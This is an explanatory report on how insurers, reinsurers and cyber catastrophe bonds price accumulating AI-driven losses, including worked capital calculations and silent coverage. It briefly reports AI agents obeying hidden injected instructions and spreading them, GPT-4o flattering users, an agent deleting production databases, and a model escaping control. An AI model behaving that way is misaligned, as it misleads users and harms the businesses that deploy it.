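# Why Insurance and Reinsurance Markets May Misprice Correlated AI Risks, and How to Fix It

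## How insurers, reinsurers and investors price and pass on risk

A company buys insurance by paying a fixed annual premium to an insurer, which covers losses the company could not easily bear alone. The insurer can afford to pay claims because few of its customers suffer a large loss in the same year. This becomes less true when one cause produces claims on many policies at once, a danger insurers call accumulation risk. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) may be increasing this risk, because thousands of companies run the same software, which AI can help criminals attack, and a growing number build their products on the same few AI models. Insurers may run short of money after a disaster if premiums are too low for this risk, but companies go without cover if premiums are too high.

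Insurers already price some of these losses through cyber insurance, which covers attacks on computer systems and failures of those systems. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) estimates worldwide cyber premiums at nearly $15 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the €2,320 billion that Allianz (2026) reports for all property and casualty insurance that year. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* forecasts cyber premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026 and $17.1 billion in 2027.

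Cyber insurers have promised to cover far more in losses than they collect in premiums. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) cites a rough estimate, from private conversations in the market, that the limits on all cyber policies add up to $400–450 billion. That is about 25 years of premiums at the present volume. The ratio gives an idea of how much insurers depend on claims not arriving together, though nobody expects every policy to pay in full at once.

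### From the policyholder to the bond investor

An American manufacturer might buy cyber cover up to $120 million, which Swiss Re estimates is the average limit among large US companies. According to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), the usual policy pays the company's own costs: investigating the incident, restoring data, replacing income lost while systems are down, and sometimes a ransom. It also pays claims from outsiders, such as customers whose data leaked. It commonly excludes war, and often the failure of infrastructure such as electricity grids.

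Suppose an attack stops the factories and costs the manufacturer $150 million. Under its policy, the manufacturer pays the first $5 million, its insurers pay the next $120 million, and the manufacturer pays the remaining $25 million. In Swiss Re's claims database, an average of ten losses a year exceeded $120 million over the past five years.

The insurer then recovers part of its payment from reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. The most common contract in cyber insurance is the quota share, under which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and pays the same percentage of every claim. The reinsurer's share averaged 47.1% in contracts in force on 1 July 2026, according to Howden Re's *Cyber's next phase starts here* (2026). On those terms, an insurer that owed $10 million of the manufacturer's claim would get back about $4.7 million. Pain notes that insurers pass on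 only 10% to 15% of premiums in mature lines such as property and liability.

Under the other main form, excess of loss, the reinsurer pays only the part of the insurer's loss that falls between an agreed threshold, the attachment point, and a ceiling. The range between the two is called a layer. The payout can depend heavily on whether the contract counts losses per event or adds them up over the year. For example, if a $100 million layer attaches at $500 million, a single attack that costs the insurer $550 million brings a payment of $50 million under either version. Two separate attacks in the same year that cost $300 million each bring nothing under per-event cover, but the full $100 million under annual cover. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, whose work Pain cites, calculated that the spate of well-known cyber incidents up to 2024 would have equalled a typical major catastrophe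 if all the losses had fallen within one annual contract.

Reinsurers buy some protection of their own, and a small share of the risk passes to financial investors through catastrophe bonds. Beazley, a London-based specialist insurer, announced a $300 million bond in December 2025 (Beazley, 2025). A Bermuda company set up only for this purpose sells notes to investors and holds their money as collateral, typically in very safe short-term assets. Beazley pays the company a premium, which goes to the investors along with the return on the collateral. If a single cyber event costs Beazley more than an agreed amount, called the attachment point, Beazley takes the collateral it needs and the investors lose that much of their principal. If no such event happens by the end of 2028, they get their money back. Because the collateral is there from the start, Beazley does not have to rely on the investors'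 ability to pay later.

The bond has three layers. The table shows their sizes and the annual probabilities that the modelling firm RMS calculated for the deal using a catastrophe model, which simulates many possible disasters. The sizes and probabilities come from Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), an entry in the trade publication's bond directory.

| Beazley's loss from one cyber event | What the bond investors pay | Modelled yearly chance of reaching this level |
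|---|---|---|
| Below $500 million | Nothing | – |
| $500–600 million | Up to $60 million of the $100 million | 2.33% |
| $600 million–$1 billion | Up to $100 million of the $400 million | 1.81% |
| $1–1.4 billion | Up to $140 million of the $400 million | 0.98% |
| Above $1.4 billion | Nothing further | – |

Older bonds, conventional reinsurers and Beazley itself carry the rest. At the end of 2025 Beazley had $670 million of cyber catastrophe bonds and more than $1 billion of cyber excess-of-loss cover, which it described as the largest programme in the market. According to Beazley's *Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR) 2025* (2026), reinsurance would reduce the cost of most cyber catastrophes, but not all. The costliest of the company's own disaster scenarios would have cost it about $274 million after reinsurance, up from $187 million a year earlier.

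Few insurers have followed Beazley. Cyber makes up only 1.3% of outstanding catastrophe bonds and similar securities, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, and reinsurers remain the main absorbers of accumulated cyber risk. The five largest reinsurers accounted for 62% of cyber premiums in 2025, according to a figure cited by Currat and colleagues. Much of the risk from a very large number of policies therefore ends up with a few reinsurers.

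Most of these contracts last a year, after which insurers and reinsurers renegotiate the price and terms, often on 1 January or 1 July. Bonds commonly run for about three years. An insurer that learns of a new danger in February can rarely charge for it on a policy it sold in January.

### What goes into a price

In its simplest form the calculation has three parts:

**Premium = expected loss + expenses + capital charge**

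The expected loss is the average of all possible annual losses, weighted by probability. Expenses include salaries, brokers' commissions and claims handling. An insurer must also hold money for years much worse than average, and the capital charge covers the return investors want for putting that money at risk.

How much money an insurer must hold depends on how bad a year it has to survive. Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, uses the 1-in-200 loss, which is the amount that a year's losses have a 0.5% chance of exceeding. Beazley's board sets its appetite for cyber accumulation at a slightly stricter 1 in 250. The table above gives a sense of the sums. If the chance of a $1 billion event is 0.98% a year, Beazley's 1-in-200 cyber loss before this reinsurance must be larger than $1 billion.

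Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 identical policies. In an ordinary year, 20 customers claim $500,000 each, for a total of $10 million. Each year there is also a 1% chance that a flaw in software all 1,000 customers use causes another 200 claims of the same size, adding $100 million.

- The expected loss is $10 million + 1% × $100 million = $11 million.
- Expenses are $4 million.
- The 1-in-200 year is one in which the flaw strikes, since 1% is more than 0.5%. The insurer therefore needs about $100 million of capital beyond its ordinary income. If investors ask 8% a year for it, the charge is $8 million.

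The total is $23 million, or $23,000 a policy. The shared flaw adds only $1 million to the expected loss, but it accounts for the whole $8 million capital charge. So tail risk, the chance of a rare loss far above the average, can dominate the price of a policy even when such a loss will probably never happen. An insurer that leaves the flaw out of its model will therefore undercharge by much more than the flaw's average cost.

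Real accounts look similar, except that they also include reinsurance. The usual measure of a line of business's performance is its loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Beazley's cyber division had revenue of $1,218 million in 2025 and claims for the year of $565 million, a loss ratio of 46%. Expenses took another $256 million, or 21%. The division also paid $337 million for reinsurance and got $116 million back. The $221 million difference is largely the capital charge, since reinsurers and bond investors put up capital that Beazley would otherwise have had to hold.

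The formula gives a technical price, but customers seldom pay exactly that. Currat and colleagues explain that the market price also depends on competition, the cost of reinsurance and how much business insurers want. When capital is plentiful, the rate (the price of a unit of cover) can fall even as the risk rises.

### Three kinds of AI risk

AI could lead to large insured losses in three rather different ways, and existing markets price them very unevenly.

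**AI-assisted attacks on many companies.** Criminals or states may use AI to find weaknesses in common software and exploit them at many companies at once. Insurers price this risk as part of the general cyber premium, not as a separate item. Munich Re's experts expect AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, to raise the frequency of attacks more than their severity in the near term (*Cyber insurance*, 2026). In the formula, that would mostly raise the expected loss. Currat and colleagues describe a more expensive possibility, in which someone uses a powerful model to exploit unpatched flaws in widely used software and thousands of insured organisations suffer losses together. That would also raise the capital charge, and ordinary claims records give little evidence of how likely it is.

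**Failure of a model that many companies use.** A foundation model is a general AI model on which many companies build their products. Three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), so a defect or outage at one of them could interrupt or corrupt work for many customers, even without an attack. Insurers mostly don't price this risk. Trout and colleagues find that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent coverage, meaning that existing cyber and liability policies would pay without naming the risk or charging for it. Affirmative coverage, which names and prices the risk, is still scarce. They advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an upstream model provider for now, because the market cannot yet insure them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting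 Company and so has an interest in new AI policies. Munich Re, by contrast, calls the AI risks in traditional cyber policies "manageable", as quoted by Currat and colleagues.

**Catastrophe originating with a frontier AI developer.** Frontier developers build the most capable AI models. One of these models could help someone make a biological weapon, bring down critical infrastructure or escape its developer's control. Trout and colleagues argue that insuring losses on this scale will require purpose-built institutions, perhaps a mutual insurer owned by the developers and backed by governments. No established market prices the whole of such a loss, but parts of it could still lead to claims on ordinary policies whose premiums don't account for it.

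### When a price is wrong

Mispricing here means setting a price that, after expenses, is higher or lower than the best available estimate of expected loss plus a reasonable capital charge. A price should be judged by what people could have known when they set it, so a disaster does not by itself prove that the premium was too low.

"Reasonable" is hard to define. In the example above, if investors grow nervous and ask 12% for their capital instead of 8%, the premium rises from $23 million to $27 million. It rises by the same amount if they still ask 8% but the shared flaw has a 5% chance of striking each year instead of 1%. An outsider who sees only the price cannot tell whether the danger is greater or investors dislike uncertainty more. Even two people who agree on every probability may disagree about whether cover is cheap.

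A year without losses does not settle the matter either. If the insurer in the example ignored the shared flaw and charged $15 million, it would still make $1 million in 99 years out of 100, and its accounts would look healthy until the year it failed. A quiet year is likely whether the danger is rare or fairly common. Its chance is 99% if the flaw has a 1% chance of striking that year, and 95% if the flaw has a 5% chance. Someone who began by thinking these two cases equally likely should lower their estimate of the flaw's expected cost by about 1.4% after one quiet year and about 14% after ten. The ten-year figure assumes that the danger stayed the same for a decade, which in cyber it does not.

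Reinsurance prices have moved faster than this. One loss-free year pushed the price of stop-loss cover, which protects an insurer against a bad total for the year, down by 15% to 20%, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber reinsurance buyers secure favorable terms at early 2026 renewals*. The drop does not prove that the new price is too low, because the old one may have been too high or reinsurers may have had more capital to use. An underwriter who had feared a much larger risk would also be right to lower their estimate more after a calm year. Beazley's figures are a better reason not to read much into good results. Its cyber loss ratio improved from 55% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, yet the company shrank its cyber business by 8.8% and judged rates in the United States "now unsustainable".

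Currat and colleagues interviewed insurers, modelling firms and supervisors but could not say whether the lack of data makes cyber insurance prices too low or too high. Some argue that cautious insurers add too much to their prices to cover what they do not know. Others point out that a truly systemic cyber event has yet to happen, and that prices may include too little to cover one.

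## How AI makes many losses arrive at once

AI can cause many of an insurer's customers to suffer losses at the same time through flaws in shared software, failures at model providers, identical mistakes by many AI agents, and cheap attacks on many companies at once.

### Why selling more policies stops helping

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies. Each has a 1% chance of a loss next year, each loss costs one unit, and the losses are independent. The insurer expects to lose 10 units, and even its 1-in-200 loss is only about 19 units.

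Now suppose that 200 of the customers use the same program, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it causes a loss at all 200. If we lower every customer's independent chance of a loss to 0.8% to compensate, the insurer still expects about 10 losses a year (8 independent ones, plus 1% × 200). But its 1-in-200 loss is now about 206 because, as in the earlier pricing example, the flaw strikes in the 1-in-200 year. It causes 200 losses, and the other 800 customers have about 6.

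Insurers normally manage random losses by selling more policies. The table shows what happens as the portfolio grows while the share of customers using the shared program stays at one fifth.

| Policies | Expected losses | 1-in-200 loss if all losses are independent | 1-in-200 loss with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 19 | 206 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 127 | 2,064 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,082 | 20,640 |

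Independent losses largely average out as a portfolio grows, so the 1-in-200 loss falls from 1.9 times the mean to about 1.1 times. When policies share a flaw, the damage from it grows in proportion to the portfolio. The 1-in-200 loss then stays at about 21 times the mean however many policies the insurer sells, so a large insurer needs roughly as much capital per policy as a small one.

An insurer could easily miss this in its claims records. Any two policies in the second portfolio have a correlation of only about 0.04, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always have losses in the same years. In years when the flaw does not strike, the insurer sees about 8 losses instead of 10, so the more dangerous portfolio looks safer. A capital standard can also fail to reflect the danger. If the flaw struck once in 250 years on average instead of once in 100, the 1-in-200 loss would be about 18,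 slightly lower than with no shared flaw, because the disaster would be rarer than the events the standard covers.

### Flaws in shared software

Companies that have nothing else in common often run the same program, or different programs that contain the same component. Usually, someone finds a flaw, the software's maker publishes a fix, and attackers use the fix to work out how to exploit the flaw and break into organisations that have not yet installed the fix. *Node2Shell* (Claessens, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers did this with a critical flaw in Node.js and .NET, two platforms for building web applications. Verizon's breach report finds that unpatched flaws are now the most common way for attackers to get in, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les failles non corrigées deviennent le principal vecteur d'attaque*.

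How many companies suffer losses together depends on how quickly attackers exploit a flaw and how quickly customers fix it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a February 2026 case in which an AI agent had found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more had joined by the seventh day. Suppose that 1,000 companies use a program and that half of those still exposed install the fix every ten days. Attackers who need 30 days to develop an attack will find 125 companies exposed, while those who need only four days will find about 760. The faster attack could therefore cause about six times as many simultaneous claims, even though the flaw and the speed at which customers install the fix are the same. This supports the argument of Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) that insurability depends on time as well as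 probability, because customers use the delay between a danger's appearance and the loss to protect themselves.

Customers also have many more fixes to install. The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). It believes that researchers found most of them with AI's help. Repairs can lag far behind discovery. Anthropic's bug-hunting programme had used its Claude Mythos model to find about 26,000 flaws by late August, but fewer than 1% had a fix (Baba Aissa 2026, *Bilan après 5 mois*). Some of the 26,000 may not be real dangers, since VulnCheck credited the programme with only 442 published vulnerabilities by 9 November (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

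Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen reports that this share has stayed stable. But a stable share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws, or roughly 1,400 instead of 670. Other counts rose more slowly. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google's researchers found an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that the US government's list of exploited flaws grew 37% faster than a year earlier, while publications rose 105%. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, advises against dividing exploited flaws by published ones. Published flaws have multiplied partly because more organisations are now allowed to assign flaws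 their official numbers.

A more basic weakness for insurers is that all these counts give a flaw that exposes three companies the same weight as one that exposes 30,000. Hinton notes that attackers reuse the same few flaws against many organisations, so accumulation could worsen even in a year when the number of exploited flaws fell.

An attack on a single software flaw does not reach every customer, because some patch in time, some keep the affected system off the internet, and some have set it up in a way the attack cannot handle. But precautions can themselves be costly. Satter (2026) reports in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* that European governments took websites offline in October 2026 after researchers used AI to find old flaws in the programming language PHP. If thousands of businesses did the same on one day, they would all lose income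 without being attacked.

### A failure at a model provider

Companies that build on the same foundation model are exposed to the same failures. The provider may suffer an outage, release a faulty update or withdraw a model that customers still rely on. Trout and colleagues estimate that the three largest providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments. As an example of a faulty update, they cite OpenAI's 2025 change to GPT-4o, which made the model so flattering that it could reinforce users' delusions. OpenAI reversed the update a week later.

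An outage and a faulty update would produce different kinds of claims. In an outage, every customer loses the service at once and gets it back at about the same time, and the main loss is from interrupted work. After a faulty update, the service still appears to work. A model that had become slightly worse at reading contracts might give thousands of businesses bad advice for weeks, and the claims might arrive months later from clients who had relied on the advice.

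If the three providers behind the 80% figure had equal shares, each would supply about 27% of deployments. If those deployments were spread evenly across the insurer's 1,000 customers, a failure at one provider could reach about 270 of them. That is more than the 200 in the example above, but probably far fewer than 270 would have a claim. A deployment may run a company's warehouse or only draft its emails, and a failure in the second would probably cause little loss. Cyber policies also usually pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours, which would rule out claims for many short outages.

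Trout and colleagues name two further limits: each provider offers several families of models that tend to fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a rival's model ready as a backup. The paper gives no data on how well these backups work. If a large provider failed, many customers would switch to its competitors within minutes and might overload them. Rival models may also run in the same data centres, since three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that AI agents use. Trout and colleagues add that the big cloud companies have a proven record of staying online, which model providers do not yet have.

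Staggered adoption limits the losses from faulty updates in particular. Many developers stay on an older model version until they have tested the new one, so the first companies to switch may discover a problem before the rest are exposed. This does not help when the provider retires the old version and everyone still using it has to switch by the same date.

Using a variety of suppliers can make losses in the worst years much smaller. Suppose the 200 customers with the shared program instead use four products, with 50 customers on each, and each product has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of losses is still about 10, but the 1-in-200 loss drops from 206 to about 61. The chance that at least one product fails rises from 1% to nearly 4%, which may help the insurer, because it will learn about the danger sooner and from smaller losses.

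### Many agents making the same mistake

A model can also cause correlated losses when its provider has changed nothing, if many companies' agents receive an input that the model handles badly. Suppose 1,000 companies let AI agents built on one model approve invoices, and a criminal designs a forged invoice that deceives one of the agents. Nearly all the agents may respond alike, so the same forgery can work at almost every company. Human clerks would vary more: some would be suspicious, and some would telephone the supplier.

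Agents can also pass errors to one another. Trout and colleagues describe hidden instructions that make an agent obey an attacker and forward the instructions to other agents. They also worry about feedback loops like those between trading programs that have caused sudden market crashes. They had found only demonstrations of self-spreading attacks, and no major loss from agents influencing one another. They estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

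The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a case of many OpenAI agents together producing one loss.

Two agents built on the same model can still differ, because their owners give them different instructions, tools, data and permissions. One may be able to pay any invoice, while another needs a manager's signature for those above $1,000. Such controls help most when companies choose them independently. If everyone buys the same agent from one software vendor and keeps the default settings, little of this variety remains. For example, researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product. Trout and colleagues say that researchers, rather than attackers, have uncovered most of the documented flaws in such tools. Developers also rebuild these systems every few months, so a hidden weakness has less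 time to spread than one in industrial machinery would.

### Cheap attacks in parallel

Skilled people used to spend weeks on a ransom attack, finding a way in, exploring the network and deciding what to steal. This limited how many victims a gang could handle at once. If AI agents do most of that work, a gang can attack many companies in parallel, even companies that use entirely different software. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments to industrial-scale use of generative AI. It also reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first.

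More attacks don't necessarily make losses arrive together. If every customer's independent chance of a loss doubled from 1% to 2%, the insurer with 1,000 policies would expect 20 losses, and its 1-in-200 loss would be about 32. It could respond by roughly doubling its price. Pricing is harder when nobody knows in advance how active attackers will be. Suppose calm and busy years are equally likely, and every customer has a 1% chance of a loss in a calm year and a 3% chance in a busy one. The insurer still expects 20 losses on average, but its 1-in-200 loss is about 43. Customers' losses are now correlated because they all depend on how active attackers are that year, even if the customers share no software.

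Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). If incidents arrived independently at a steady rate, chance would almost never produce such a large gap. But the article does not give the number of clients, and two fortnights are weak evidence of a trend. Marsh's US and Canada cyber head, Meredith Schnur, attributed "a significant number" of the incidents to AI, though this is her expert judgement rather than a measurement.

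Satter reports that in a wider Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and incident response firms, most also described dramatic increases in breaches in October. Many put the rise at 30% to 100%. The answers came from the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan, so a local cause is unlikely. The increase is still modest by catastrophe standards. An insurer that expects 10 losses a year would have less than one extra loss if the rate doubled for one month, whereas the shared flaw in the example multiplies a whole year's losses by 20.

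The survey also showed that companies under attack depend on the same limited pool of outside specialists, and in October there were not enough of them. On one day the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. A company that waits a week for help may lose another week's income, so claims can become more expensive just as they become more numerous. Property insurers face the same problem after a storm, when builders are scarce and raise their prices. If the shortage made each of the 200 losses in the example 50% larger, the 1-in-200 loss would rise from about 206 to about 306.

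Attackers face bottlenecks too, because a gang still has to persuade its victims to pay and then launder the money. AI may speed up the persuasion, but banks and police can still obstruct the payments.

### Whether AI helps defenders more

Defenders have some good reasons for optimism, because the tools that find flaws for attackers can also find them for software developers. Developers can search their own code before release, and a flaw they remove then will never cause a claim. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites a VulnCheck researcher who believed in July that AI had so far helped research more than exploitation. Microsoft's experience fits this view. Hinton reports that the company published 1,415 vulnerabilities in October 2026, up from about 100 a month before June, and that attackers had exploited only one of the October flaws when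 it published them.

Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, expect discoveries of new software flaws to peak and then fall, because they think AI is mostly working through a backlog of familiar mistakes in decades of old code. They compare this to "format string" flaws, which researchers first recognised in 2000. Discoveries of those flaws rose until 2005 and then declined.

A software fix protects only the customers who install it, and it can help attackers find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated. Google's researchers think that criminals may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program than to search for unknown flaws. Greig reports that they attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to rapid attacks of this kind on dangerous flaws. The number of flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed rose only from 8 to 11 a month (Woollacott).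 So a defender who finds and fixes a flaw makes customers who install the fix promptly safer, but may put slower ones in more danger for a while.

deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, takes both sides of this seriously. deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business and so has products to sell, expects code eventually to be harder to exploit than ever, but calls the transition a critical window of risk. For insurers the window matters more than the destination, because they sell cover one year at a time. They could be right about AI making software safer by 2035 and still collect too little for 2027.

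The benefits will also be uneven. Large software companies can check their code with AI and push updates automatically, while a small manufacturer may run a program whose maker no longer exists. More than a third of the flaws under active attack date from 2025 or earlier, according to Talos. Average security can therefore improve without reducing the largest loss, if the companies left behind still share the same old software.

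### Is a model failure like a hurricane?

Insurers have long experience with correlated losses from natural catastrophes. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that foundation model failures are different. A hurricane comes from outside the economy, and its damage grows with its strength, which meteorologists can measure. A model failure needs no outside trigger and has no obvious scale of severity. According to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker also says that natural catastrophes have clearer limits in place and time, whereas a faulty model can cause losses across industries and countries at once.

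The lack of an outside trigger is the weaker part of the argument, because a policyholder has no more control over the model provider than over the wind. Leung and colleagues accept that the loss is still random and that insured companies have little power to cause it. The origin matters more for prediction, because a provider may replace its models several times before an insurer has collected enough data on the first one, while storms follow the same physics as they did a century ago.

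Insurers could probably rate outages by severity. Providers publish status pages and reports on past failures, and an insurer could combine the length of an outage with the number of customers who depended on the service. Subtle errors would be much harder to rate. If a model misreads contracts, perhaps nobody will know when the errors began, how many contracts were affected, or which of the lawsuits that followed would have happened anyway.

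Spreading exposure across regions may protect reinsurers less against AI losses than against natural disasters. A reinsurer that covers hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan can reasonably hope not to pay for both in the same year, but customers in both places may use the same AI model, so one fault could cause losses in both. Pandemics also cross borders, so this problem isn't unique to AI. A reinsurer could try to spread its exposure across AI providers instead, but three providers hold most of the market, so it would have few to choose from.

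Leung and colleagues also go too far in claiming that the maximum loss has no bound and that no buyer would pay a premium reflecting it. Policy limits cap what insurers can owe, even if the total is enormous, and each year's premium has to cover the expected loss and the cost of capital, not the full worst-case loss. In the example of 1,000 policies, if investors ask 8% a year for capital to cover losses between the mean and the 1-in-200 level, the premium before expenses is about 10.7 units when losses are independent and about 25.7 with the shared flaw, or 2.4 times as much. Some customers might pay that. If a flaw could strike 800 of the 1,000 customers instead of 200, and the expected number of losses stayed at 10, the premium would be nearly seven times the independent one, and far fewer customers would pay it. Whether cover is affordable therefore depends on how many customers a single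 flaw can strike, which companies and insurers can partly change.

A provider can reverse a bad model update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas nobody can stop a storm. Reversing the update stops new losses, but it does not undo decisions customers have already made on bad advice.

An outage is enough like a hurricane that insurers can adapt familiar methods. A quiet error is harder to handle, particularly for reinsurance that pays per event. If an insurer has 300 claims from customers of one model over eighteen months, it may have to prove that a single fault caused them before it can add them together to reach the attachment point. Leung and colleagues say it would count against their view if a serious provider failure caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market.

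## Which existing policies would pay for AI losses

Most companies have no insurance policy that mentions AI. They have separate policies for data breaches, bad advice, injuries to customers, damage to buildings and lawsuits against directors, and an AI failure can lead to a claim on any of them. Which one pays depends on the kind of harm and on definitions that insurers mostly wrote before AI was common. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named four AI losses that involve different policies, but did not say which policy would pay for which loss. The four losses were payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms an outsider, and an outage at an AI provider.

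### One model error, five policies

Suppose an update makes a popular foundation model occasionally confuse metric and imperial units, and the provider takes six weeks to notice. Thousands of companies use the model, and the error harms many of their customers and some of the companies themselves.

| Policy | A loss caused by the error | Would the policy pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions (E&O) | An engineering firm specifies beams that are too weak, and its client has to replace them | Probably |
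| General liability | A garden shop's chatbot recommends too much pesticide, and a customer falls ill | Probably |
| Property | A factory sets an oven too hot and has a fire | Probably, because these policies usually cover fire whatever caused it |
| Directors' and officers' liability (D&O) | Shareholders sue directors for saying the company had tested its AI properly | Possibly, unless the directors knew this was false |
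| Cyber | A wholesaler's AI agent orders far too much fish for weeks | Doubtful, because nobody attacked the system and it never stopped working |

Professional liability is the simplest case, because an engineering firm owes its client competent work whether an employee or a model did the calculation. General liability mostly covers physical harm, which leaves a gap if a customer loses only money. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) describes a scenario in which a chatbot promises customers warranties that the company never offered. The loss falls outside the usual terms of both cyber and liability policies because it involves no computer break-in or injury. The scenario comes from a report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and Armilla, which sells AI insurance and so benefits if companies worry about such gaps.

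Cyber policies are the hardest to predict. They usually pay after a "security failure" or "unauthorized access", but an AI agent may do damage with access that its owner gave it. In an example from the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), an agent that a company uses to repair security flaws exploits one of them, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data, although it had permission to be on the network. In a similar real incident, an AI coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026, according to Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). A policy that covers the acts of a "user" may not cover an agent at all if it defines a user as an employee or contractor, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS.

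Several policies might also cover the same loss. Leung and colleagues point out that one incident could be a cyber event, an AI agent failure and an excluded general liability event at once. The customer's insurers may then disagree about which of them should pay, even if they agree that one of them should.

### Why silent coverage is a pricing fault

Suppose one insurer sells all five kinds of policy, and each year there is a 1% chance of a model error that costs it $20 million on each kind. The property department worries about hurricanes that could cost $300 million, so it gives little thought to a rare $20 million loss, and the other departments may do the same. But the error would cost the insurer $100 million in one year. On the terms of the first pricing example, with capital costing 8% a year, the insurer should collect $1 million a year for the expected loss and $8 million for the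 capital, or $9 million in total. If no policy mentions AI, probably nobody adds up the five exposures or charges the $9 million.

Old premiums may already cover some AI losses, since engineers confused units long before they used AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers at Lloyd's of London, notes that its members do not necessarily regard reliance on AI as a new exposure, because it may resemble reliance on junior staff. If the model makes mistakes as often as junior staff did, the expected loss has not changed. But a model used by a thousand firms can start making the same mistake at all of them in the same week, which junior staff would not do. The old premium may therefore cover the $1 million but not the $8 million. An insurer could need a higher premium even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people.

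Silent coverage also makes prices difficult to correct later. Trout and colleagues note that AI claims are scattered across departments, so managers cannot see where exposure is building up and no team gains enough experience to price the risk well. They repeat an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. The estimate can only be rough, since they also report that many insurers have no data on their exposure.

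### The lesson of silent cyber coverage

Insurers have previously misjudged what their property policies covered. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion and claimed on its property policies, which covered damage to data and software. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded warlike acts, and Western governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck because it read the exclusion as applying only to traditional warfare, and an appeal court agreed in 2023. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

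Without waiting for the courts, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, told its insurers that their policies could no longer leave cyber losses unmentioned and had to either include or exclude them. The requirement began with property policies in 2020.

The comparison with AI holds in the most important respect, since in both cases insurers wrote broad policies at prices that did not reflect a danger that arrived later. Merck's case also shows that insurers cannot count on an old exclusion to protect them from a loss its drafters did not foresee.

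AI, however, is harder to separate from other risks. An insurer can exclude malware from a property policy and still cover ordinary fires, but a policy that excluded AI would be worth much less to an accountant who uses it all day. Leung and colleagues add that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background.

CSIS proposes a different, less convincing distinction. It argues that a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software, whereas a defect in a foundation model could cause losses at thousands of companies. But the NotPetya malware did spread from company to company. CSIS is more convincing when it argues that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and that companies are adopting AI much faster than that.

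Lloyd's has also been less forceful this time. In May 2026, it said AI was raising new questions about what cyber policies cover, according to *Lloyd’s warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (Wells, 2026). It urged insurers to make their wording clearer and more consistent but did not order them to.

### What underwriters believe

Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. They contrast this with a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

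The underwriters were more confident than "nearly half" suggests. The Lloyd's Market Association survey received 144 responses in mid-2025, 94% of them from underwriters. Of the respondents, 45% said customers' risk management was adequate to make the risk acceptable in most cases. Another 37% said it was adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18% said it was inadequate.

This doesn't prove that underwriters are complacent. They were asked about AI in general, including self-driving cars, while the Deloitte figure covers only autonomous agents. A company could manage a simple chatbot well but lack a mature system for managing agents. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters may have picked safer customers, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

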